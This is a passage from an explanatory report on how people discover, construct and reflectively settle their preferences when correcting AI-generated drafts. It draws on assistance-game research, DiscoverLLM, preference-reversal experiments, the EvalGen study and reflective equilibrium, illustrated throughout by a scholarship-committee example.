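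Chan and colleagues also tested an arrangement closer to drafting, in which the system goes first and either picks an option itself or lets the principal choose. When trained with simulated people who were still learning their preferences, the system learned to first deliver options evenly so that the person could form an opinion of each, then watch what the person chose, and finally settle on one. A system trained with people who already knew their preferences skipped the first step. This suggests showing a new principal a range of drafts before giving much weight to her critiques.

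### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Someone who learns poorly alone can be easier to assist than someone who learns well. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and the principal follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, where she asks for the same option again if it just yielded a 1 and otherwise switches to another at random. She does badly alone. If one option yields a 1 in 70% of rounds and the other in 50%, she leaves the better one after 30% of its rounds and the worse one after 50%. In the long run, she still chooses the worse option 37.5% of the time.

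But her requests reveal every payoff, because she asks for the same option again if its payoff was 1 and for a different one if it was 0. The system can therefore follow the best bandit strategy available, as if it had seen the payoffs itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret any player could achieve. In their simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the pair's regret was 3.5, against 3.2 for the best player without help, a difference they attribute to approximations in training the system.

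How well assistance works depends on how much the principal's requests reveal about what she wants. Across several kinds of simulated learner, those whose first five requests carried more information about the best option had lower regret when assisted (correlation −0.82). It may therefore help to ask a principal how she liked the last draft as well as what she wants next, because her next request may blend her reactions to everything she has seen.

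The system can interpret these signals only if it has a roughly accurate model of how the principal learns. The next table shows how much assistance changed the total payoff over 50 rounds for four kinds of simulated learner. The mostly greedy learner picks the option with the best average so far, but chooses at random one time in ten. The Thompson sampling learner picks each option with probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. The upper-credible-limit learner favours options that might still turn out well.

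| How the principal learns | System assumes the right method | System assumes she is mostly greedy | System assumes she already knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |

Three of the four learners would have been better off with no help than with a system that assumed they knew what they wanted. A system that assumed the learner was mostly greedy helped all four, so a rough model of learning may be enough. But some other wrong assumptions did harm. A mostly greedy learner lost 2.18 when the system assumed she was a Thompson sampler. Chan and colleagues did not test real people, and it isn't clear which of these learning rules, if any, describes someone correcting drafts.

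### What changes of mind reveal

A system that discards early critiques because the person was still learning could lose useful information. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that someone who is still learning can sometimes reveal more about their preferences than someone who already knows how things work.

In the simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons and receives an apple or a banana. Suppose the buttons have no effect on which fruit appears. Someone who knows this presses either one, so an observer can't infer their taste in fruit from their choices. If a learner who doesn't know this yet presses the first button, gets an apple and presses the same button again, they probably like apples. If they switch, they probably prefer bananas. An observer can't infer the preference from the first press alone, only from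 whether the learner switches after seeing the fruit.

A system can benefit from watching a person learn only if it expects the person to be learning. Giles and Chan ran a larger simulation on a five-by-five grid, in which the system had to identify the person's preferences from 25 possibilities, so a blind guess would give the right answer a probability of 4%. After watching 181 attempts by a learner, a system that assumed the person already knew the task had barely improved on that figure, and the earliest attempts misled it most. Mistakes about the details of how the person learned did less damage. In one case, the system still gave the right answer a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings it might have assumed.

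The order of critiques therefore matters. The usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model assumes that all of a person's choices come from the same fixed scores, so a choice made on the first day counts as much as one made after a month. Giles and Chan mention a common workaround, which is to let people practise before collecting any data. A person specifying something for herself can't easily do that, because the practice is part of the process. The system could instead mark early critiques as provisional, but *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, reports that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from committed ones.

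### Learning by reading drafts

The chair had to run a scholarship scheme to learn whether she liked it, but people can often learn whether they like a piece of writing just by reading a draft. Kim and colleagues used this idea to build DiscoverLLM, a method for training language models to help people who can't yet say what they want, like the user who knew only that the tone of the personal essay was wrong.

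They train the model on conversations with a simulated user, another language model with a hidden set of wants arranged in trees, with general wants at the top and more specific ones below. For example, a user might start out wanting a poem that includes an animal. Below that want is a pet, and below the pet are a cat and an indoor setting. The user can become aware of a want only after becoming aware of the one above it.

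Write $I_t$ for the wants the user is aware of at turn $t$, and $R(I_t)$ for the hidden wants directly below them. After the model's reply $r_t$, the user's state becomes

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{\, i \in R(I_t) : \phi(r_t, i) = 1 \,\}$$

The function $\phi$ equals 1 if the reply contains a draft that satisfies want $i$ or if the reply raises that want directly, and 0 otherwise. So the user adds every want within reach that the reply has brought up.

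The question about tone fails because the simulated user can state only the wants in $I_t$. In the essay example, the user is aware of wanting a unique tone. Below that is a want for something personal but composed, and below that is the kind of essay the user eventually settles on. The user can't yet name the second want, so asking "What tone would you like?" leaves the state unchanged. A draft with a personal but composed tone satisfies that want, and the user recognises it. A question that offered this tone by name would also work, so the advantage comes from giving the user something concrete to react to.

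Near misses also count towards revealing a hidden want. If the want is a cat and the draft has a dog, the dog adds 0.25 towards a threshold that the simulator sets at random between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.6, the third near miss makes the want "emerging", so that the user can hint at it, and three more make it fully clear to the user. A reply with three different near misses scores 0.75 and passes this threshold in one turn, so offering varied options can save several turns. The overemotional essay and the distant one could both have helped the user in this way.

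During training, each reply earns a reward for the wants it uncovers, less a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward} = \big(|I_{t+1}| - |I_t|\big) - \min\big(\lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \text{length} - \tau),\ 1\big)$$

Kim and colleagues measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most of the training, $\lambda$ was 0.001 and $\tau$ was 250. A reply of 750 tokens that uncovers three wants therefore scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The penalty never exceeds 1, so length can cancel out at most one discovery.

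The trees come from finished stories, articles and drawings. A language model lists the features of a finished work and then makes them more and more general. The simulated user's deepest wants are therefore features of an existing work, although the user isn't aware of most of them.

### Results with simulated users

In the main tests, each conversation lasted five turns. The discovery score is the percentage of hidden wants that the user became aware of, leaving out those that every model uncovered and those that none did. These are the scores for models based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

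| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| No extra training, but with instructions to help the user discover wants | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM, two stages of training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

DiscoverLLM had a clear lead in two tasks but not in technical writing. Kim and colleagues think this is because it varied features that technical articles share, when it should have got those right first. They report more consistent gains with a second small model, Qwen3-8B.

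*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a training method that rewards replies for their estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. In the paper's study with 201 judges, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. But with Kim and colleagues' simulated users, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training, which mainly taught the model to ask clarifying questions. However, they designed their simulated users to be unable to answer open questions, so the result is partly due to the test's design.

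Kim and colleagues also tested the models with CollabLLM's own kind of simulated user, who has a complete document in mind and can answer questions about it. DiscoverLLM still produced the documents closest to the target, scoring 0.274 on a measure of overlap, compared with 0.239 for the untrained model and 0.214 for CollabLLM. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on users who can't answer such questions.

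The trained models also behaved rather like the bandit system that explores before it settles. The untrained Qwen3-8B model almost always revised a single draft, offering one version every time in 91% of three-turn stretches. After the first stage of training, it went too far the other way, giving only sets of options or questions in 43% of stretches. The version with the best discovery score in creative writing mixed the two approaches most evenly. Even excluding wants that no model met, its final texts met only about a third of the most specific ones, so five turns were far from enough.

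### The study with 75 people

Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three models based on Qwen3-8B. One was Qwen3-8B without further training, one was the same model with instructions to help users discover what they wanted, and one was DiscoverLLM. CollabLLM wasn't part of this study. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the model and rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

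Among people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% gave a rating of 8 or more, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the model with instructions. If each group had 25 people, those shares are 21, 20 and 18 people. DiscoverLLM's lead over the untrained model would then be one person, which is no evidence of a difference. Other results were somewhat more favourable. Satisfaction with DiscoverLLM was already high at the third turn, while the other models needed more back-and-forth, and people using DiscoverLLM took no longer than the rest. Some participants thought the model had anticipated what they wanted, but others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

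The method also assumes that people keep a want once they have discovered it, and the conversations support this within a single sitting. Kim and colleagues found real reversals in only 4 of the 75 conversations, such as a person who asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. But the average session lasted about 15 minutes, so this is weak evidence that people would want the same things the next week.

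We would also expect few reversals if the drafts had given people their wants. Someone who reads a poem about a cat and decides to keep the cat may have had a hidden liking for cats, or may have formed the preference on the spot, as advocates of preference construction would say. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model only discovery. Their simulated users can recognise only wants they were already disposed to have. A real person may start with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what that person ends up wanting. The training reward can't distinguish discovered wants from newly formed ones, because every want a simulated user can acquire is in the tree from the start.

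Even direct experience doesn't always reveal a stable preference, as Tufano found with the students who tasted the vinegar drink.

### Wants that need an explanation

People can also learn what they want by being told relevant facts, and sometimes trying things isn't enough. The chair may have no opinion on whether to pay an award monthly or in one sum until someone explains that a lump sum could reduce a student's other financial support, which she wouldn't learn from looking at more drafts.

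*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a distinction from economics to separate three kinds of preference. People can state some preferences when asked, such as a price limit. They can form others only after seeing examples, and still others only after someone explains something they don't know, such as how two fabrics differ.

In a test of this idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could state a preference on all ten without help, and 44% asked for both kinds of help at some point. People went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation. The features people needed help with varied a good deal from person to person, so a system can't rely on a fixed list of things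 to explain.

These figures show that people had something to say after getting help. Saracay and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't blank, and they didn't test whether people would have been happier with the sweater they described. The examples could just as easily have suggested answers as revealed preferences people already had.

The same paper tests five leading language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers. Each customer has a target item but begins with preferences on only a few of its features, about 4 of 37 on average for clothes. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommends five items, and the customer picks one using only the preferences formed by then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences at the start. When it had to converse with the customer instead, the customer picked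 the right item 27.6% of the time. No model got above 56% in conversation in any of the three product categories, partly because customers often couldn't recognise the right item when it was on the list. The tests predate June 2026, and newer models may do better.

By this report's definitions, the customers in Saracay and colleagues' paper are discovering what they want, as in DiscoverLLM, because each has a fixed target from the start and never revises a preference. Saracay and colleagues instead describe the customers as constructing preferences.

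### When the preference itself changes

All the models so far assume that the principal's real preference stays fixed while she learns about it, which a system can't easily check. If the chair spends three years asking for small awards and then asks for a full scholarship, she may have learned that she was wrong, or her preference may have changed. Her old critiques were mistakes in the first case, but in the second they were accurate when she made them.

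*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that actually change. An assistance game is a model in which a person and a system share a goal that only the person knows. In this version, the person sees her current preference at the start of each round and takes an action. The system sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same payoff. The person always knows what she currently wants, whereas Chan and colleagues model someone who is still finding out.

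Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a pair of algorithms, one for the person and one for the system, that together earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, apart from a shortfall whose average per round shrinks to zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held assumption about the difficulty of computing is false. The guarantee holds however the preferences change, but it requires the person to follow her algorithm too, which few people correcting drafts would do.

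It also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so that the system can't affect it. Without this condition, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose there are ten possible preferences, the person has nine signals to tell the system which one she has, and the system earns a payoff only if it identifies the preference correctly. An opponent who sets each new preference after studying how the person and system have behaved can limit their expected success to at most half of the rounds. A single fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would have been right in at least 90% of them. The weaker standard requires 63% of that, or about 57% of rounds, so the pair fails to meet it too.

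This is a worst case, with preferences chosen to make the pair fail. There is no reason to expect drafts that influence the chair to push her in the most damaging direction, so a system might still learn her preferences well. But a guarantee that holds under such influence would need an assumption about how what she sees changes her preferences.

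## The view that preferences are made in the judging

Suppose the scholarship chair gets an application unlike any she has seen. The applicant left school at sixteen to look after her father and now, at thirty-one, is finishing her exams at night. The chair can't say how many marks that should be worth. She may have an answer that she can't put into words, or she may need to make the award and see how it turns out. Or she may have no answer yet, and form one when the system asks her to rank this applicant against Ben. Her answer would then depend partly on the comparison and on how the system asks.

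Psychologists use the term preference construction for the forming of preferences during judgment. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of experiments on it and opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third, whose position matches preference construction, says "they ain't nothing till I call them".

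Slovic sides with the third umpire only on choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. People facing these choices work out an answer at the time rather than looking it up in a stored list of preferences. They might start from a number they have just seen and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or bring in a new consideration that favours one option. Different ways of asking encourage different strategies, which can lead to different answers.

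### One trade-off, two answers

If a preference exists beforehand, any fair method of measuring it should give the same result, just as two kinds of scales should show the same object to be heavier. Preference reversals break this rule. In one pair of bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic offered to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, 87% of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price for the riskier one. A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether people's preferences were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Slovic reports that this explained only 10% of the reversals, and that in the other 90% choosing and pricing gave different results.

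Another experiment in Slovic's review is closer to the chair's problem because it concerns how people weigh one criterion against another. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one of the four figures missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers imply which programme they would have picked at the original figures, and only 4% of these implied choices favoured the one that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people who have to choose rely on the most important feature because that is easy to do and to justify, while filling in a figure makes them work out a trade-off.

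The same thing could happen to the chair. When she moved Amara (need 8, grades 5) above Ben (need 5, grades 9), the system inferred a weight on need above 4/7. Suppose it had asked instead what need mark would make Amara exactly as deserving as Ben, and she had said 9.5. Then

$$9.5w + 5(1-w) = 5w + 9(1-w),$$

which gives a weight of about 0.47. At that weight, Ben beats the real Amara by 7.1 to 6.4. Both questions are reasonable ways to ask about the same trade-off, and a system that learns only from choices between drafts would never discover the conflict.

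A defender of prior preferences can point to two market experiments that finally eliminated preference reversals, using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But penalties may only teach people to be consistent, and consistency may not show that someone had a preference all along.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 business students. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then gave the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy it.

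Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Each fifth contained only about 11 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but students with higher numbers tended to offer more for all six products. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better-rated wine above the other, so they knew which products they liked more even though they didn't know how much to pay for them.

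Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. In their example, a buyer would accept anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle, she could say yes or no. But once she says yes, she has to value the rare bottle at more than $25, and her later answers stay consistent with the first. Anyone looking at her prices afterwards would see an orderly pattern and might conclude that she had stable values from the start.

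In another experiment, 90 students sampled an unpleasant noise, then named the lowest payment they would accept to listen to it for different lengths of time. Some priced the shortest duration first and worked up, and others started with the longest.

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
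| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money to hear longer noises, but the group that began with the shortest noise asked for $1.77 to $1.99 more at every length. Neither group had much idea what to charge for the first noise, so their opening prices were fairly close even though one noise was six times as long as the other. The group that began with the shortest noise then raised its price as the noises got longer, while the other group lowered its price as they got shorter.

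Practice didn't remove these effects. In a further experiment, students who had first considered a payment of 10 cents for hearing the noise asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60. The gap did not narrow over nine rounds. When Ariely and colleagues used auctions, bids converged within each auction but stayed apart between auctions with different starting figures, as Tufano found with his vinegar drink.

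In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that people who have sampled an experience sometimes still have no prior sense of whether it is good or bad. This is also a problem for the view that people learn what they want by trying things.

However, in the noise experiments, the starting figure made no detectable difference to where students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus. They may have had a settled dislike of the noise and constructed only its price. This suggests that a principal's ranking of two drafts could be more stable than her marks out of ten. But the road-safety experiment shows that rankings also depend on the method, at least when they require a trade-off between criteria.

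### When the draft changes the problem

Design researchers reached a version of this view by studying how designers work. Donald Schön, and later Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross, argued that a designer's understanding of the problem develops together with the solution. The designer learns something about the problem from a sketch and uses it to draw the next one.

The chair's problem could change in the same way. She asks for a ranking by need and grades, and the first draft puts three students from one school at the top. She now thinks the awards should also be spread across schools. No weight on need can express this, because an applicant's value now depends on who else is on the list. The next draft gives each school one award, and she notices that a school with forty applicants gets no more than a school with two. By the end, the drafts have helped to define a different problem from the one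 she started with.

*How Systems Treat Intent* describes a design tool that supports this way of working. The tool, CoExploreDS, proposes both problems and solutions, and the ones the user accepts determine where the exploration goes next.

### The EvalGen study

The best-known evidence from work with language models comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar and colleagues. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several alternative checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades.

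Nine people who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They worked with 100 tweets. GPT-3.5-Turbo was instructed to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants could change the task, and one did. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and the other seven chose criteria first.

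Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted the criteria they had. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns. At first, they failed any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

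Hashtags caused a different difficulty, because some outputs kept them from the original tweet and others dropped the symbol, turning "#Nike" into "Nike". One participant, who had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Of two others, one wanted "Nike" left out altogether and the other wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the hashtag symbol.

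Several participants changed earlier grades. One instead twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades, like the wine buyer who treats her first answer as a precedent. Participants' ratings of how well the final checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues think participants gave low ratings mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria.

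Some of the criteria depended on the outputs people saw. If the model had returned only proper nouns, the two participants would have had no reason to relax their rule. Another participant said they would judge length by comparing the outputs in a batch and checking those of unusual length. With a different model, these standards could change even if the person's aims stayed the same. Shankar and colleagues therefore doubt that the criteria would have settled in a longer session. They compare this to a court of law, where standards keep developing as new cases come in.

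The study can't test that prediction, because it followed each person for only one session. The participants also judged tweets the researchers supplied, so they had less reason to arrive with firm standards than they would for their own products.

The move from "all" to "most" doesn't require a new preference, either. Someone could believe throughout that more proper nouns are better. A thumbs up or down forces them to pick a cut-off, and a sensible cut-off depends on which outputs are available. This drift might not have appeared if participants had compared pairs of outputs instead. The hashtag example is better evidence that judging creates preferences, because people had to settle a question they apparently hadn't considered.

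### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the two stages more cleanly. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each read three requests to a language model, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers to each request and could revise their criteria or add more.

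The experts already had many criteria before they saw any answers. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to contain less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the recommended daily amounts of fibre and protein. But reading the answers changed what the dietitians wrote about. They wrote no criteria beforehand about whether an answer was easy to understand, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

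People also started to ask for things they had just seen. After reading answers with clear lists and an encouraging tone, experts added criteria for bulleted lists and for affirming what a student got right. When five language models went through the same two stages, their criteria shifted in the same direction. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether the participants were overfitting, meaning that their criteria fit these particular answers too closely.

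Some late criteria were preferences people already had. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet only after an answer recommended it, but she had probably disapproved of it for years and hadn't thought to mention it. The request for a bulleted list is more likely to have come from reading the answers. But everyone in a field read the same answers, so the study can't show that different answers would have led to different criteria.

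*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that makes this dependence easier to see. The tool generates many versions of a text from one request, finds the main ways their style varies, and turns these into sliders, such as one for warmth. Sixteen people tried it and found the sliders useful, but 15 of them said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. The sliders reflect how one model varies its answers to one request, so a different model would probably produce different sliders, and the writer might end up wanting something else.

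We can't tell from the study whether these writers recognised an existing preference or formed one while moving the sliders, because none of them saw two different sets of sliders for the same text.

### Two fair runs with different results

If the construction view is right, the chair could go through the process honestly and carefully twice and end with two different specifications. For example, she might accept any weight on need between 0.4 and 0.8.

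1. In the first run, the system shows her Amara and Ben. She puts Amara first and treats that as a precedent. After a few more comparisons, the weight settles at 0.7.
2. In the second run, the system asks what need mark would make Amara equal to Ben. She says 9.5, treats that as a precedent, and the weight settles at 0.47.

The next year, the first specification ranks Chloe above Dan, by 6.8 to 6.6, and the second ranks Dan above Chloe, by 7.1 to 5.9. On this view neither result is a mistake, because the chair had no preference about the exact trade-off that either run could have gotten wrong. The chair who gave up on full scholarships after one student dropped out is different, because she would have been happier with the scheme she abandoned.

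The usual tests wouldn't reveal the problem. Once the chair has set a precedent, she judges new applicants by it, so each specification could predict her judgements well within its own run. The coactive guarantee could also hold in both runs, with different true weights $w_*$ in each. Low regret in either run would show that the system had learned that run's weights, but not that the chair had them before the run began.

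Different results don't prove construction either, because people sometimes judge the same case differently on different occasions. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to compare runs that start from different drafts with runs that repeat the same drafts.

It hardly matters that another sequence of drafts would have led to a different but equally good cover letter. The sequence matters a great deal in the case of Chloe and Dan, because the question the system happened to ask first determines which of them gets the money.

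### Building a preference well

The constructive reply is that people who build their preferences can do so well or badly, just as an architect can design a sound or an unsound building. Simon (2008) notes that Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), like Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic before them, compare preferences to the product of architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that people construct them rather than uncover them.

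Research on how people construct preferences also suggests how to construct them well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommend breaking a complex value into parts and having people consider each part before combining them. They were criticising surveys that ask what people would pay for something like cleaner air. Such surveys can mislead. In an experiment Slovic describes, 41% of the participants chose better air quality over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. Under the recommended approach, the chair would consider need, grades and family duties separately before looking at a full ranking.

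Slovic also draws on Philippe Delquié, who holds that the process should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. A system could follow this advice by asking about the same trade-off in two ways. If the chair's choice implies a weight above 0.57 and her fill-in answer implies 0.47, the system should show her the conflict and let her resolve it, instead of keeping whichever answer came first.

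She should also weigh different reasons and work out a justification she is prepared to defend. Slovic accepts that different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. Having a reason isn't enough, since people sometimes defend choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness.

The later studies add practical steps. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people reassess outputs after changing their criteria, as teachers re-mark essays after revising a marking scheme partway through. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write detailed criteria before seeing any outputs, then review outputs if there is time. *How Systems Treat Intent* recommends recording which parts of a specification came from the user and which from the system, so that the user can later question what the system added.

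The person helping has some responsibility too. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that when a doctor's explanation of treatments helps to form a patient's preference, the doctor can't claim to be only a neutral source of information. The doctor should help consciously, while taking care not to dominate. The designer of a drafting system is in much the same position.

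Following these rules would remove differences between two runs that arise only because the chair never noticed a conflict in her own answers. The runs could still differ for other reasons.

### Where each account fits

The obvious objection to the construction view is that people have some preferences before they judge anything. The dietitians knew how much sugar was too much before they read the models' answers, and a chair who won't fund her own relatives didn't form that preference by looking at drafts. Nearly all of Ariely and colleagues' students agreed on which of two wines was better. In the EvalGen study, eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, though it is hard to know how much the suggestions influenced them. Slovic himself applies the construction view only to difficult choices.

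A single specification can therefore contain preferences of different kinds. *How Systems Treat Intent* distinguishes three reasons why a request might leave something out, and they call for different responses from a system:

| Why the detail is missing | Example for the chair | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| She has an answer but hasn't conveyed it | Relatives of committee members can't win | Propose an interpretation and let her correct it |
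| She has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others | How much caring for a parent should count | Show varied options and let her respond |
| Any reasonable choice would do | The font of the printed list | Pick a default that she can change |

The first row fits the view that drafts reveal existing preferences, and the second fits the view that judging drafts constructs them. Learning by trying doesn't fit neatly into either view. The chair may not know whether a full scholarship would satisfy her, but there could still be a fact about it.

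Systems don't always match their method to the kind of gap. The review behind this taxonomy found that systems often show people something to react to even when those people already know what they want, partly because options have become so easy to generate. If the chair already has an answer but can only pick from a list that omits it, she has no way to give it. The review classifies systems by the assumptions about users built into their designs, so it doesn't measure how often real users have no preference.

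A system could check whether a principal had a preference before she judged any drafts by starting her from different first drafts. If she rules out relatives whichever draft she starts from, she probably brought that rule with her. If the weight she gives to caring for a parent varies more between different first drafts than it does when she repeats the same drafts, the system has found a question that she still needs to decide.

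## The view that reflection settles what a person wants

Suppose the scholarship chair has found that she still needs to decide how much caring for a parent should count. On the view in this section, what matters is whether she stands by her answer after comparing it with her general principles and her judgements of other applicants, and revising whichever of these she can't defend. It doesn't matter much whether she had an answer before the system asked.

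This gives her a reason to rely on the specification even if she made up part of it while drafting. Most adults hold values they didn't have as children, including some they picked up by accident from a teacher or a book. We don't usually think those values are any less their own. We would worry more about a value that someone would drop after thinking it over. On this view, criteria drift can even be a good sign. The participants in Shankar's study who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" changed a principle because it gave results they couldn't accept.

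### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that we justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule produces an inference we can't accept, we change the rule, and when an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, we give up the inference. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

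John Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its end point reflective equilibrium. He applied it to considered judgements, which people make calmly, with the relevant facts, and without a personal stake in the answer. He and later writers distinguish a narrow equilibrium, in which a person's principles fit her judgements of cases, from a wide one, in which she has also considered rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant facts about the world. The chair reaches a narrow equilibrium once her rule matches her rankings. To reach a wide one, she would also have to consider, for example, the argument for drawing lots among qualified applicants, and find out whether students with low grades usually finish their degrees.

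In the drafting cycle, the specification corresponds to the principles and the drafts to the cases. But when the chair's critique conflicts with the specification, most drafting systems revise only the specification. Reflective equilibrium allows the critique to be revised too, so the system would sometimes have to tell the chair that her correction contradicts a rule she approved, and ask which she wants to keep.

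### Two ways to repair a conflict

Suppose the chair replaces the weighted formula with a rule in words that need comes first and grades only break ties. The next draft gives awards to Grace and Farid, who both have 9 for need and 3 for grades. The chair approves of Grace's award, because Grace's grades fell while she was nursing her mother. She rejects Farid's, because he simply stopped going to classes.

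Her rule now conflicts with her judgement of Farid. She could change the rule by requiring at least 4 for grades, with an exception for applicants who care for a relative. Or she could keep the rule and change her mind about Farid, perhaps because she decides the money is for people who need it and that she had been treating it as a prize for good behaviour.

The order in which the chair reads the files can also affect the outcome. If she reads Farid's first, the obvious fix is a minimum grade with no exception, since nobody has needed one yet. That rule then excludes Grace. The chair may add the exception then, or she may feel that she can't reject Farid for his grades and accept Grace with the same ones. If she reads Grace's file first, "need first" gives a result she likes, so she may trust it more when it favours Farid.

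### Where the adjustments stop

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a formal model of this process in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). They score each combination of a theory and a set of judgements by how well the theory accounts for the judgements, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the judgements are to the person's initial ones. The person picks the best theory for her current judgements, then the best judgements for that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

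Their model uses sets of sentences with logical relations between them, but a much simpler version works for the chair. Let

$$\text{score} = 0.5A + 0.3S + 0.2F$$

Here $A$ is the share of her current judgements that the rule matches, $S$ is 1 divided by the number of clauses in the rule, and $F$ is the share of her first judgements that she keeps. The weights are only for illustration. At first, she thinks Grace should get an award and Farid shouldn't.

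| Rule | Grace | Farid | $0.5A$ | $0.3S$ | $0.2F$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need first | Award | Award | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Need first, minimum grade | No award | No award | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Need first, minimum grade, exception for carers | Award | No award | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In every row, the rule fits the judgements perfectly and no single repair would raise the score, so the process could stop at any row.

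If the chair repairs the rule first, she compares the three rules with her original judgements, leaving out $F$ because it is the same for all three. "Need first" matches one of the two judgements and scores 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. The rule with the exception matches both and scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, so she adopts it and stops in the last row. If she keeps "need first" and repairs her judgements, changing her mind about Farid scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, while keeping her original judgement of him scores 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. She gives Farid the award and stops in the first row. She could also have ended up in the middle row by adopting the minimum grade before seeing Grace's file and then changing her mind about Grace to fit the rule.

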